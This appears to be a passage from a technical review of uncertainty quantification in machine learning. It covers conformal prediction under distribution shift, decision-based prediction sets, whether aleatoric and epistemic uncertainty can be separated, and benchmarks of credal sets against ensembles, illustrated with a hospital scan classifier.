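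In 2019, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues proposed one repair, which is to reweight the calibration scores. If children made up 10% of the old patients and are 50% of the new ones, each child in the calibration set gets a weight of 5 and each adult a weight of 0.56. The threshold is then the score below which 90% of the total weight lies, with the new patient's weight included as if that patient's score were infinite.

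Reweighting needs no new diagnoses, only enough new scans to estimate how the mix has changed. But it can require a lot of old data. If two of the 19 calibration scans came from children, a new child's scan would account for 20% of the total weight. That is more than the 10% error rate, so the set would have to include every label. Reweighting also assumes that a given scan means the same thing as before, so it wouldn't help with the new scanner, which changes how healthy tissue looks.

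Another repair is to keep adjusting the error rate, as Gibbs and Candès suggested in 2021. After each patient, the hospital checks whether the set contained the true label and updates its working error rate:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.045, which makes the next sets larger, and a success raises it by 0.005. The two balance at one miss in ten. Over 1,000 patients, coverage is certain to be within about two percentage points of 90%, however the data change.

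This requires a steady supply of true labels, ideally before the next patient arrives, but biopsy results take time. The guarantee also holds only on average over time. A classifier could satisfy it by giving nine of every ten patients a set containing every label and the tenth an empty set.

If the hospital can get a batch of labelled scans from the new setting, the simplest fix is to calibrate again on those, which restores average coverage. But the threshold would still be a compromise between easy and hard cases. Zhou and colleagues address this by using part of the new labelled data to train a second, "audit" model, which predicts whether the old network will be right, and the rest for calibration. With two classes, the audit model's estimate can replace the network's confidence. If the network gives disease a probability of 0.95 but the audit model estimates that it is right about only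 60% of such scans, the probabilities become 0.60 and 0.40, and the set is more likely to include both labels.

They tested this on artificial data with five classes, using between 200 and 5,000 labelled cases from the new setting, and on images of tumour tissue, using 200 to 2,000. In the tissue test, 90% of the images came from the hospital that supplied the training data and 10% from another. Every method reached 90% coverage on average, including ordinary conformal prediction, because all of them were calibrated on the new mix. But ordinary conformal prediction covered clearly fewer than 90% of the cases that the old network handled badly, with or without temperature scaling. Audited sets covered more of these cases while staying about as small on average. Retraining the network also helped with the hard cases on the artificial data, but it made the sets larger for easy and hard cases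 alike unless there were many new labels.

One version of the audit also guarantees coverage for hard cases, but the guarantee weakens as the audit model puts more cases in the wrong group, especially if the group is small. If the target is 90%, hard cases make up 10% of patients, and the audit model misplaces 2% of all patients, the guaranteed coverage for hard cases is only $0.9 - 1.1 \times 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.68$.

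### Prediction sets for cautious decisions

The linearity argument for a single distribution assumes that the doctor wants the best average result. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, consider a doctor who instead wants a result that is very likely to be at least acceptable. For an error rate $\alpha$, an action's "value at risk" is the highest benefit that it reaches with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. The doctor chooses an action $a(x)$ for each scan, together with a promised benefit $\nu(x)$, and tries to make the average promise as high as possible while keeping

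$$P\big(u(a(X), Y) \ge \nu(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $u$ is the benefit of an action given the true condition.

They prove that this doctor loses nothing by seeing only a prediction set, provided it is the right one. The best strategy is then to choose the action whose worst result across the labels in the set is least bad. This rule resembles Gamma-maximin, except that it compares worst actual results over a set of labels rather than worst expected results over a credal set.

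The benefits in their test with chest X-rays show how the rule works. Three of the four actions are enough for the example:

| | No action | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of being normal and a 10% chance of having COVID-19. Doing nothing has the highest expected benefit, at 9, compared with 4.4 for more tests. But a prediction set with 95% coverage for this patient alone has to contain both labels. The worst-case benefit is then 0 for doing nothing, 2 for quarantine and 4 for more tests, so a cautious doctor orders more tests.

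In the full test, choosing the action with the highest expected benefit meant taking no action for more than 60% of the COVID-19 patients. With sets designed for the decision and an error rate of 2%, that share fell below 10%, and the average benefit fell by less than 5%. These sets also did better than standard conformal sets. In a second test, with film recommendations and an error rate of 5%, sets designed for the decision reduced the number of bad recommendations by three quarters and the average benefit by 15%.

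The X-ray result depends heavily on the table of benefits, however. In this table, ignoring COVID-19 is so mild a mistake that a doctor who maximises expected benefit should take no action until its probability reaches 43%. If missing a case is a critical error, its value should be lower than the 0 it has now. At −100, the same doctor would act at any probability above about 5%. A single distribution with a realistic table could therefore prevent many of the same mistakes.

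Value at risk has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how bad the worst outcomes are. With an allowed error rate of 2%, it treats a 1% chance of death the same as a 1% chance of a headache. It suits a doctor who has a reason, such as a safety rule, to care about a fixed success rate better than one who wants to avoid disasters.

The right prediction set also depends on the decision. Kiyani and colleagues build their sets from the network's probabilities and the table of benefits, so a doctor with different priorities would need different sets, whereas one calibrated distribution can serve both doctors. The guarantee of an acceptable result also assumes exchangeability, so it fails after a change of scanner or patients, just as ordinary coverage does. The theorem assumes an ideal decision-maker, and only experiments can show whether real doctors do better with sets.

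## Can aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty be told apart?

Referring scan B to the specialist but not scan A makes sense only if the hospital can tell which kind of uncertainty each scan has. It needs a definition that separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, and a score, computed from the networks' outputs, that follows the definition. Critics have challenged the definition mostly with small constructed examples and the scores mostly with experiments.

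### A bit of uncertainty that more data can't remove

Kendall and Gal described epistemic uncertainty as the part that enough data can explain away. Young gives a counterexample with only two possible inputs, $X = 0$ and $X = 1$, and a hidden bit $J$ that is equally likely to be 0 or 1:

1. All the training examples have $X = 0$, and their labels are fair coin tosses whatever $J$ is.
2. The label at $X = 1$ always equals $J$.
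3. The classifier has to predict the label at $X = 1$.

We can think of $X = 0$ as adults and $X = 1$ as children. Half the adults with a certain kind of scan are ill. Children with such scans are either all ill or all healthy, but nobody knows which because the hospital has only scanned adults.

The uncertainty about the first child's label is 1 bit. Knowing $J$ would remove all of it, so the entropy splits into aleatoric and epistemic parts as $1 = 0 + 1$, and the whole bit counts as epistemic. But the adults' labels contain no information about $J$, so adding more of them would not reduce the uncertainty. It therefore isn't epistemic under the usual definition, which is uncertainty that more training data would remove. It can't be aleatoric either, because a single labelled child removes it. Young concludes that this definition contradicts the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, mutual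 information.

In a noisier version, 10% of the children are exceptions to whichever rule holds. The split for a child is then $1 = 0.469 + 0.531$, the same as for scan B. One labelled child lowers the epistemic part to 0.211 bits on average, and a second lowers it to 0.120. Young divides the total into three parts:

- **Aleatoric uncertainty** would remain even if $J$ were known (0.469 bits here).
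- **Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty** disappears with more data from the same source (0 bits).
- **Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty** disappears only with data from a different source (0.531 bits).

The example is extreme because the training data include no children. If even a tiny share of the patients are children, more data will eventually remove the epistemic part, and the standard definition works again. But this may take a very long time. If one patient in ten thousand is a child, the hospital needs roughly ten thousand scans to learn what it could learn from one scan of a child.

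Young adds that calibration checks would not reveal the problem, but that is true only on average over many hospitals with different values of $J$. In any one hospital, a test on labelled children would soon show that 0.5 is wrong.

New data can move uncertainty from one kind to the other. Suppose $J$ and $Y$ are the results of two separate fair coin flips, and we want to predict $Y$. Knowing $J$ wouldn't help, so relative to $J$ the whole bit of uncertainty is aleatoric. Then we learn that the two results match. The chance of heads for $Y$ is still 0.5, so the total uncertainty is still one bit. But knowing $J$ would now tell us $Y$, which makes that bit epistemic.

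### Reducible by which data?

Most practitioners would probably say that uncertainty is "reducible" if some data would reduce it, even if more data of the kind already collected would not. By that definition, the uncertainty about the child is epistemic. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's test gives the same result, because the modeller can see a way to reduce the uncertainty.

Young accepts that this is coherent, but points out that reducibility then depends on which data are available, which is the claim behind the three-way division. Young also argues that common practice relies on the narrower meaning. Researchers often validate an epistemic score by showing that it shrinks as the dataset grows, and some systems respond to a high score by collecting more data from the usual source.

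The reply works as a defence of the definition. If epistemic uncertainty is defined as uncertainty about the true class probabilities due to lack of knowledge, with no mention of reducibility, the example causes no difficulty. The practical complaint is harder to dismiss, because the hospital can't tell from a single epistemic score whether to collect more scans or different scans. But a system that requests a label for the scan it is uncertain about would request one for the child's scan, which would solve the problem. The complaint therefore applies to systems that can only choose among scans like the ones they already have.

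### Starting from the decision

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* recommends replacing the two categories. Bickford Smith and colleagues list several quantities that researchers have called aleatoric uncertainty, including the randomness in the process that produced the training labels, the average entropy of an ensemble's members, and the entropy that would remain in the prediction after training on unlimited data.

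The entropy that remains in a network's predictions after unlimited training data can differ a lot from the aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose a network is too simple to distinguish two equally common kinds of scan, one always from ill patients and the other always from healthy ones. Even after unlimited training data, it will output a 0.5 probability of illness for both, which is 1 bit of entropy. The aleatoric uncertainty is zero, because the scan determines the label.

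Their alternative builds on the measure of uncertainty described earlier, the expected loss of the best available action. Let $h(p_n)$ be that loss under the prediction after $n$ examples. For a given plan for collecting data, they define

$$\text{reducible uncertainty} = h(p_n) - \mathbb{E}\big[h(p_\infty)\big],$$

where $p_\infty$ is the prediction after unlimited data collected according to the plan. The split depends on the loss, the learning method and the plan.

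In the noisy version of Young's example, the doctor's uncertainty about a child is 0.5 units of harm. If the doctor scans more adults, the uncertainty stays at 0.5, so none of it is reducible. If the doctor scans children instead, they eventually learn that the probability of disease is 0.9 or 0.1. As with the specialist for scan B, this halves the expected harm on average, so half the uncertainty is reducible. Since nobody has unlimited data, Bickford Smith and colleagues prefer to estimate the expected reduction from a batch of realistic size.

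On this view, mutual information is only an estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove, and often a poor one. Suppose the hospital has seen no patients with a certain scan and starts with a flat prior over the disease probability. The total uncertainty is 1 bit and the mutual information is 0.279 bits. Enough data would remove the whole bit if all such patients are ill, but none of it if exactly half are. The estimate of 0.279 is correct on average over the prior but wrong in both cases. In simulations by Bickford Smith and colleagues, the error shrank as data accumulated.

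Mutual information is nevertheless useful for choosing which examples to label. In their experiments it did better than total entropy, even where total entropy was the better estimate of the long-run reduction. They suggest this is because engineers acquire labels a few at a time, and mutual information more closely tracks the short-run gain in knowledge about the network's weights.

A drawback of the decision-based approach is that two doctors with different losses get different splits between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for the same scan. The hospital therefore can't report one epistemic score that means the same to everyone.

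### Does mutual information behave like a measure of ignorance?

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2023), Wimmer, Sale and colleagues listed properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have and checked whether mutual information, the epistemic part of the entropy split, has them. According to Grünefeld and colleagues' summary of the results, mutual information isn't highest under complete ignorance, and it changes when all the plausible probabilities shift by the same amount.

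Both failures are easy to reproduce. A flat distribution over the disease probability, the usual Bayesian picture of complete ignorance, gives a mutual information of 0.279 bits. Scan B's two networks give 0.531 bits, and two networks that assign probability 1 to opposite answers give 1 bit. Whether this is a fault depends on what one wants to measure. Someone who is sure that the disease probability is either 0 or 1 knows more than someone with a flat distribution, but also has more to gain from learning the true probability, and mutual information measures that gain.

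Shifting two networks' outputs by the same amount can change the mutual information. It is 0.029 bits for outputs of 0.4 and 0.6, but 0.108 bits for 0 and 0.2. Toure and Stephens defend this behaviour because a change from 0 to 0.2 is large for a rare disease. They argue that a measure that treated the two pairs alike would, like variance, be barely affected by disagreement about rare classes.

Both papers also claim a third failure of mutual information, that it need not rise when the plausible probabilities spread out around the same mean. This can't be right under the usual definition of such a spread. The entropy of the mean stays the same, and the average entropy of the members can only fall because entropy is concave. Mutual information is the difference between the two, so it can only grow.

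Another limitation is that the two parts must add up to the total. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* that when the aleatoric part is at its maximum, the epistemic part must be zero. If a scan is both badly blurred and of a kind the networks have never seen, a doctor might want high values for both, but the formula can't produce them.

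### Two estimates that rise and fall together

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be separated in practice. They computed both for thousands of ImageNet photographs, using twelve methods that produce a second-order distribution, including deep ensembles, dropout and evidential networks. For every method, the rank correlation between the two uncertainties was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means they rank the photographs identically. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods. With correlations this high, a hospital would refer mostly the same patients whichever uncertainty it used to select them.

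Some correlation between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is natural, because ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones and networks therefore train on fewer of them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate this natural correlation at 0.45 or less by comparing how much human annotators disagree with the networks' epistemic estimates. The true correlation could be higher, because the comparison relies on the estimates it is meant to evaluate, and a small number of annotators gives only a noisy measure of ambiguity.

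de Jong and colleagues think that correlation is the wrong test. If ambiguous images really are the less familiar ones, two perfect estimates would be correlated as well. They recommend changing one kind of uncertainty at a time and watching the estimate of the other, which should stay put. To change epistemic uncertainty, they trained networks on between 1% and 100% of the data. To change aleatoric uncertainty, they shuffled between 0% and 100% of the training labels. They then measured how closely each estimate followed the error rate.

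| Size of the correlation with the error rate (ideally 0) | Aleatoric estimate as the dataset grows | Epistemic estimate as labels get noisier |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained on ImageNet | at least 0.90 | at least 0.90 |

All three rows show results for deep ensembles using the entropy split. For the ensembles trained from scratch, the epistemic estimate did fairly well, and almost perfectly on ImageNet. The aleatoric estimate failed in both cases. On CIFAR-10 it rose as the training set grew, probably because networks trained on very few images memorise them and become overconfident.

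Both estimates failed for the pretrained ensemble. The epistemic estimate was very small throughout because the three members started from the same pretrained weights, which limited how much their predictions could differ. This failure matters because few hospitals would train a network from scratch.

These correlations describe averages over a whole test set, at a handful of dataset sizes and noise levels. They don't show how large the unwanted changes were. De Jong and colleagues also acknowledge that a good average result wouldn't guarantee correct estimates for individual images.

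Toure and Stephens found that pretraining had a similar effect in Bayesian networks. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the training labels with random ones, then divided the percentage rise in epistemic uncertainty by the percentage rise in aleatoric uncertainty. This ratio should be close to 0. For Bayesian networks trained from start to finish on CIFAR-10, it was at most 0.04 with mutual information. When they put a Bayesian final layer on top of a frozen pretrained network, it was between 0.74 and 1.83.

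They attribute the difference to the training method. But the frozen network also had a different architecture from the one trained throughout, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. They also tested only how noisy labels affect the epistemic estimate. The effect of dataset size on the aleatoric estimate, where de Jong and colleagues found the worst failures, remains untested for these networks.

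Toure and Stephens suggest that pretraining explains much of what Mucsányi and colleagues saw, since the study's ImageNet networks were pretrained. But pretraining can't explain all of it, because the study's CIFAR-10 networks, which de Jong and colleagues describe as trained from scratch, had even higher correlations.

### Questions with more than one answer

An epistemic score can do well on a test where every input has a clear answer, even if it doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Any uncertainty in such a test comes from missing knowledge, so a measure of total uncertainty would also work. The score therefore needs to be tested on ambiguous inputs as well.

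Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues ran such a test on language models in *The Illusion of Certainty* (2025). Grünefeld and colleagues report that existing estimators in that test fell to nearly random performance once the questions involved more than trivial aleatoric uncertainty.

Later work on language models suggests one reason. A model asked "Who won the championship in 2024?" may pick one sport and give the same answer every time. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that uncertainty scores were lower for such underspecified questions than for questions the model got wrong. Scores based on agreement between repeated answers are unreliable here because they can't distinguish a consistent arbitrary choice from knowledge. For some models, it worked better to ask directly how sure they were.

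*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) points out that a model's answers vary when it doesn't know the facts as well as when the question is ambiguous, so a measure of ambiguity based on answers also picks up lack of knowledge. It proposes looking at the different interpretations of the question instead. The resulting estimates were less correlated with epistemic uncertainty, but detection of ambiguous questions improved only from 60.9 to 63.3, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

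The same thing could happen with an ambiguous scan if all the networks resolved the ambiguity the same way. Both parts of the entropy split would then be small.

### Values that a small ensemble can't produce

Part of the problem is arithmetic, because an ensemble of $N$ networks can produce only certain pairs of aleatoric and epistemic values. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) works out which pairs are possible.

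With two networks and two classes, the aleatoric part is 0 only if both networks are certain. The total uncertainty is then 0 if they agree and 1 bit if they disagree, so no pair of networks can have a total of 0.5 bits that is entirely epistemic.

To find the limit between these two points, suppose the first network is certain that the patient is healthy and the second gives the disease a probability of $s$. Writing $H(s)$ for the entropy of a split between $s$ and $1-s$, we get

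$$\text{aleatoric} = \tfrac{1}{2}H(s), \qquad \text{total} = H\!\left(\tfrac{s}{2}\right).$$

For any given total, no other pair of networks has a lower aleatoric part, so these are the highest epistemic values that two networks can reach:

| Second network's disease probability | Average probability | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.052 | 18% |
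| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.469 | 0.361 | 0.108 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.811 | 0.500 | 0.311 | 38% |
| 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.918 | 0.459 | 0.459 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.993 | 0.234 | 0.758 | 76% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

If the average probability of disease is below 1/3 or above 2/3, more than half of the uncertainty must count as aleatoric, regardless of what caused it. A hospital that referred patients only when the epistemic share exceeded one half could never refer a patient with an average probability of 0.1, even if the training data contained nothing like that patient's scan.

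Larger ensembles can produce more combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Along the limiting curves, at most one network is uncertain, so the aleatoric part is at most $\log(2)/N$, or $1/N$ bits. All the impossible pairs have an aleatoric part below this bound, which is 0.5 bits for two networks and 0.1 for ten. When the average probability of disease is 0.1, the highest possible epistemic share is 23% for two networks, 57% for five (four certain of health and one at 0.5) and 100% for ten (nine certain of health and one certain of disease). Christensen and colleagues proved that these curves are the true limits for two classes, but they have only numerical evidence for more classes.

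### Epistemic collapse

Several researchers have noticed that the epistemic estimate shrinks as networks get larger, even when the training data stay limited. This effect is known as epistemic collapse. A partial explanation is that larger networks tend to be more confident, which pushes their average prediction toward 0 or 1, where the arithmetic prevents a small ensemble from having a high epistemic share.

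Christensen and colleagues trained networks with between 4 and 41 million weights on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits, leaving out three of the ten classes to use as unfamiliar inputs. Both parts of the uncertainty fell as the networks grew, but the epistemic part fell faster, so its share of the total dropped to about 20% for the largest. Adding networks to the ensemble raised this share. Some of that rise is a statistical artefact, because mutual information computed from only a few networks is too low on average. They corrected for this.

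The larger networks were also more accurate and better at detecting the missing classes, so some of the fall may reflect a real decrease in epistemic uncertainty. But the aleatoric estimate often detected the missing classes better than the epistemic one, which suggests the formula was counting epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric.

The limits only set the maximum disagreement between the networks, and don't explain why real networks often disagree less. Andreas Kirsch has suggested that a very large network itself behaves like an ensemble, so much of the disagreement averages out before anyone can measure it.

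Young describes another way to get the same result, with networks trained on many simulated versions of a problem. If each version of the two-input example has its own hidden bit, predicting 0.5 for a child gives the lowest average loss, so every well-trained network will learn to output 0.5. The networks then agree exactly, as they do for scan A. In an experiment with eight networks, their mutual information fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 at the end, while the correct value stayed at 0.53.

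This result doesn't apply directly to an ordinary ensemble trained once on one dataset. For that case, Young analyses linear models with more weights than training examples. The variance of their predictions is proportional to the square of the scale of the random starting weights, so doubling that scale quadruples the reported epistemic uncertainty, although the data and the problem are the same. Deep networks are more complicated, but Young's result is a good reason not to take the absolute size of the disagreement between ensemble members at face value.

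### Learning about ambiguity from annotators

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) reports much better separation. A concept bottleneck model first predicts attributes that people can understand, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, then predicts the final label from them. The paper's model adds five small prediction layers to one language network. For each attribute, the lowest and highest probabilities from the five layers define a credal set (a set of probabilities, not labels).

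The two scores come from different places. The epistemic score is the variance among the five layers. The aleatoric score comes from a separate output, which they train to predict how much human annotators disagreed. On reviews that the model hadn't seen, they compared the aleatoric score with the annotators' actual disagreement:

| Correlation with annotator disagreement | Credal concept model | Best baseline |
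|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 0.74 to 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Hate speech | 0.41 to 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Emotions | 0.18 to 0.20 | 0.12 |

The figures are for the versions built on smaller language networks. The large improvement appears only for restaurant reviews, and that comparison is uneven because the baselines weren't trained on the annotators' disagreement.

In a further test on the reviews, the correlation without the separate output was 0.356, the same as for the best baseline, so the credal sets and the five layers contributed nothing to it. Training the output to estimate noise from ordinary labels raised the correlation to 0.523, and training it on the annotators' disagreement raised it to 0.785. About 60% of the improvement therefore required training on the annotators' disagreement. The epistemic score's correlation with errors was almost the same in every version, at 0.28 to 0.29.

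It is also doubtful that the score measures aleatoric uncertainty about the final label. For the reviews, "disagreement" means the share of annotators who marked an attribute as "unknown". Annotators did this for 25% of the labels about food and 75% of those about noise. They will naturally choose "unknown" for noise when a review never mentions it, and a network can learn to detect that omission without learning anything about ambiguity. When Mukherjee and colleagues sorted the reviews by both scores, the model's accuracy was 86% for those with low epistemic and high aleatoric scores, but only 79% for those where both were low. If the aleatoric score measured randomness in the final label, one would expect lower accuracy where that score was high.

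The two scores differ because they are learned from different information. The paper argues that they can't collapse into one because they depend on different parameters, but two separate outputs can still learn the same thing. Mucsányi and colleagues got a similar result, a rank correlation of only 0.15, when they paired the entropy of an ordinary network with a score based on distance from the training data. However, they had tuned the distance score on the same kind of distorted images used to test it, and its advantage disappeared when the distortion was stronger.

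A hospital could apply the same idea by asking several radiologists to read a sample of its scans. Their readings would give the network direct evidence of which images are ambiguous, whereas a single label per scan gives only indirect evidence. But the network would learn how often radiologists disagree, not how often such patients are ill. If all the radiologists made the same mistake, their agreement would look like certainty, as it does when all the networks make the same mistake.

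## Do sets of probabilities detect errors and unfamiliar inputs better?

A good epistemic score should be high when the networks get a scan's disease probability wrong. Researchers can't check this on an ordinary dataset, because it has one label per scan and no record of the true class probabilities. They instead compare credal sets, which contain probability distributions rather than labels, with other outputs on three practical tests: catching errors, spotting unfamiliar inputs and choosing which examples to label.

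### Three substitutes for the truth

In selective prediction, the classifier abstains on its most uncertain cases, and researchers measure its accuracy on the rest. Averaging this accuracy over abstention rates from 0 to nearly 100% gives the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. If a network classifies 95% of scans correctly, a random ranking scores 0.95 and a perfect ranking, which rejects all the mistakes first, scores 0.999. Scores for accurate networks therefore fall in a narrow range, and a more accurate network can get a higher score without ranking its scans any better.

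To test OOD detection, researchers mix familiar and unfamiliar images and rank them by epistemic uncertainty. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image ranks above a randomly chosen familiar one. Random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and perfect separation scores 1.

Active learning starts with a small labelled dataset. In each round, engineers get labels for the examples that the classifier is most uncertain about, then retrain it. The score is the average test accuracy over all rounds.

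### The same predictions as a distribution and as a set

A credal method can beat an ensemble simply because its networks are better trained. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed this problem in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* by using each collection of predictions twice. They weighted the predictions equally to form a second-order distribution, and used the credal wrapper's construction to form a credal set. The averaged prediction determined the label in both cases, so accuracy was the same and only the uncertainty scores differed.

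They tested six kinds of model: deep ensembles of five networks, three kinds of ensemble that need less computation, with four members each, and variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout, with ten draws each. They trained each kind ten times on every dataset. For the distributions, they measured epistemic uncertainty by mutual information, by variance summed over the classes, and by a Wasserstein distance, which is the sum of the predictions' distances from the single distribution closest to all of them together. For the credal sets, they used the entropy difference, the generalised Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision.

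One of the datasets, Camelyon17, closely resembles our hospital's change of scanner. It consists of microscope slides of lymph nodes from five Dutch hospitals. The models trained on slides from three hospitals that used one make of scanner, and the test included slides from two others that used different makes. The other datasets were CIFAR-10 and photographs of six types of ship.

| Average score | Mutual information | Variance | Wasserstein | Entropy difference | Hartley | Maximum mean imprecision |
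|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Selective prediction* | | | | | | |
| Lymph nodes, same hospitals | 0.960 | 0.963 | 0.963 | 0.959 | 0.963 | 0.963 |
| Lymph nodes, other hospitals | 0.964 | 0.967 | 0.968 | 0.961 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| Ships | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.981 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.976 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| *OOD detection* | | | | | | |
| Ships or ships from other collections | 0.869 | 0.866 | 0.882 | 0.852 | 0.886 | 0.877 |
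| Ships or distorted ships | 0.825 | 0.830 | 0.851 | 0.793 | 0.856 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-10 or house numbers (SVHN) | 0.766 | 0.769 | 0.817 | 0.780 | 0.830 | 0.804 |
| CIFAR-10 or clothing | 0.864 | 0.847 | 0.873 | 0.874 | 0.880 | 0.863 |

For selective prediction, the best and worst measures differed by at most 0.007. On the slides from other hospitals, the Wasserstein distance significantly outperformed every other measure for all six kinds of model, but its average lead over the Hartley measure was only 0.0003. The significance test compares ten paired runs, so it can detect a difference that is consistent but too small to matter to a hospital.

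The models' average scores were also better at the unfamiliar hospitals, mostly because dropout gave very uneven results at the familiar ones. But with the Wasserstein distance, the deep ensemble's score fell from 0.976 at the familiar hospitals to 0.962 at the unfamiliar ones.

The measures differ more in OOD detection, where the Hartley measure on credal sets has the highest average score in all four tests. For CIFAR-10 and house numbers, it scores 0.830 and mutual information scores 0.766. But replacing mutual information with the Wasserstein distance, while still using a distribution, closes about four fifths of that gap. The best credal measure beats the best distribution measure by only 0.003 to 0.013. The choice of measure for a credal set can make a much larger difference. On the distorted ships, the scores range from 0.793 to 0.856.

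The entropy difference came last in six of the eight tests. Maximum mean imprecision, a substitute for the Hartley measure that takes less computation, did worse than the Wasserstein distance in all four detection tests. The two representations also differ less than their names suggest. With only two networks, the Wasserstein distance and maximum mean imprecision are always equal (0.8 for scan B), although the first is computed from a distribution and the second from a set.

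The kind of model mattered more than either choice. On the distorted ships, a deep ensemble with mutual information scored 0.882, while variational inference with the Hartley measure scored 0.730. Wang and colleagues conclude that neither representation is better in general. They tested only one way of building credal sets, and no dataset had more than ten classes.

### A wider benchmark

The benchmark in *probly* covers 23 methods, with three runs of each. It ranks images by total uncertainty for selective prediction and by epistemic uncertainty for OOD detection, generally using the measure originally proposed for each method. Far OOD images, such as textures, are very different from the training images, while near OOD images show new classes that resemble the training classes.

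| | ImageNet, selective prediction | ImageNet, near OOD | ImageNet, far OOD | CIFAR-10, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.912 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.952 |
| Relative likelihood | 0.927 | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.951 |
| Several Bayesian priors | 0.934 | 0.800 | 0.823 | 0.898 |
| Network with interval outputs | 0.921 | 0.754 | 0.755 | 0.812 |
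| Decalibration | 0.860 | 0.644 | 0.678 | 0.600 |
| Evidential network | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.890 |
| Posterior network | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.887 |

A single ordinary network is hard to beat at selective prediction. On ImageNet, the deep ensemble improves on it by only 0.008 and requires training and running ten networks. Ensembles and the credal methods that train many networks have a clearer advantage in OOD detection. The two credal methods that use a single network do worse than the ordinary network, so a credal output doesn't guarantee good detection. Evidential and posterior networks also do poorly, which fits the earlier criticism of how they learn their uncertainty.

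The credal wrapper reused the deep ensemble's trained networks, so this comparison also uses the same predictions for both methods. Far OOD detection scores rose from 0.820 to 0.828 on ImageNet and from 0.928 to 0.952 on CIFAR-10. But the uncertainty measure also changed, from mutual information to the entropy difference, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the credal set. In a separate test, *probly* kept the deep ensemble and replaced mutual information with a measure based on how often the most probable class is wrong. The ensemble's score for separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers fell from 0.948 to 0.877. The new measure is zero whenever all the networks favour the same class, which they usually do, even on unfamiliar images.

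On the same pair of datasets, a deep ensemble with mutual information scored only 0.782 in Wang and colleagues' study, which used five networks per ensemble instead of ten and different image sizes and training settings. The gap of 0.166 between the studies is many times larger than the benefit either study found from credal sets. A hospital would probably gain more from training its networks well than from changing how it represents their disagreement.

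### Which examples to label

In *probly*, choosing which examples to label by total uncertainty usually worked at least as well as choosing them by epistemic uncertainty, although epistemic uncertainty should be the best guide if it is what more data can remove. On CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble's average accuracy was 0.843 with either. On a synthetic tabular dataset with five classes, it was 0.857 with total uncertainty and 0.783 with epistemic uncertainty, both lower than the 0.875 of a single network trained on randomly chosen examples.

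The credal wrapper was less affected by the choice, scoring 0.858 with total and 0.837 with epistemic uncertainty in the same table. But a single network scored 0.890, higher than either ensemble method, by choosing examples whose two most probable classes had nearly equal probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the ensembles beat this network, but much of their lead came from being better predictors, since they matched its score even with randomly chosen examples.

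The proposed explanation is that aleatoric uncertainty tends to be high near the boundaries between classes, where a new label can be very informative. However, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that choosing examples by mutual information worked better than choosing them by total entropy in their experiments, so the better measure seems to depend on the data and the model. When epistemic uncertainty does worse, the reason may also be poor estimates of it rather than a flaw in the approach.

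### Do credal sets contain the truth?

Some datasets have labels from many annotators for each image. These labels give an approximate distribution over the classes, so one can check directly whether a credal set contains it. *probly* ran this check on microscope images of mouse bone, MRI scans graded by quality, and computer-drawn circles and ellipses with ambiguous shapes and colours.

| | Credal wrapper: coverage | Average width | Relative likelihood: coverage | Average width |
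|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse bone | 3% | 0.14 | 5% | 0.16 |
| MRI quality | 23% | 0.13 | 83% | 0.67 |
| Drawn shapes | 30% | 0.12 | 8% | 0.09 |

Most of these sets miss the annotators' distribution. On the MRI scans, the one method with high coverage achieved it with intervals so wide that they barely constrain the class probabilities. The average prediction of the wrapper's networks was off by 0.17 to 0.22 on the three datasets, more than the typical width of the wrapper's intervals. The networks were therefore often wrong in the same direction, and the range of their predictions understated the error.

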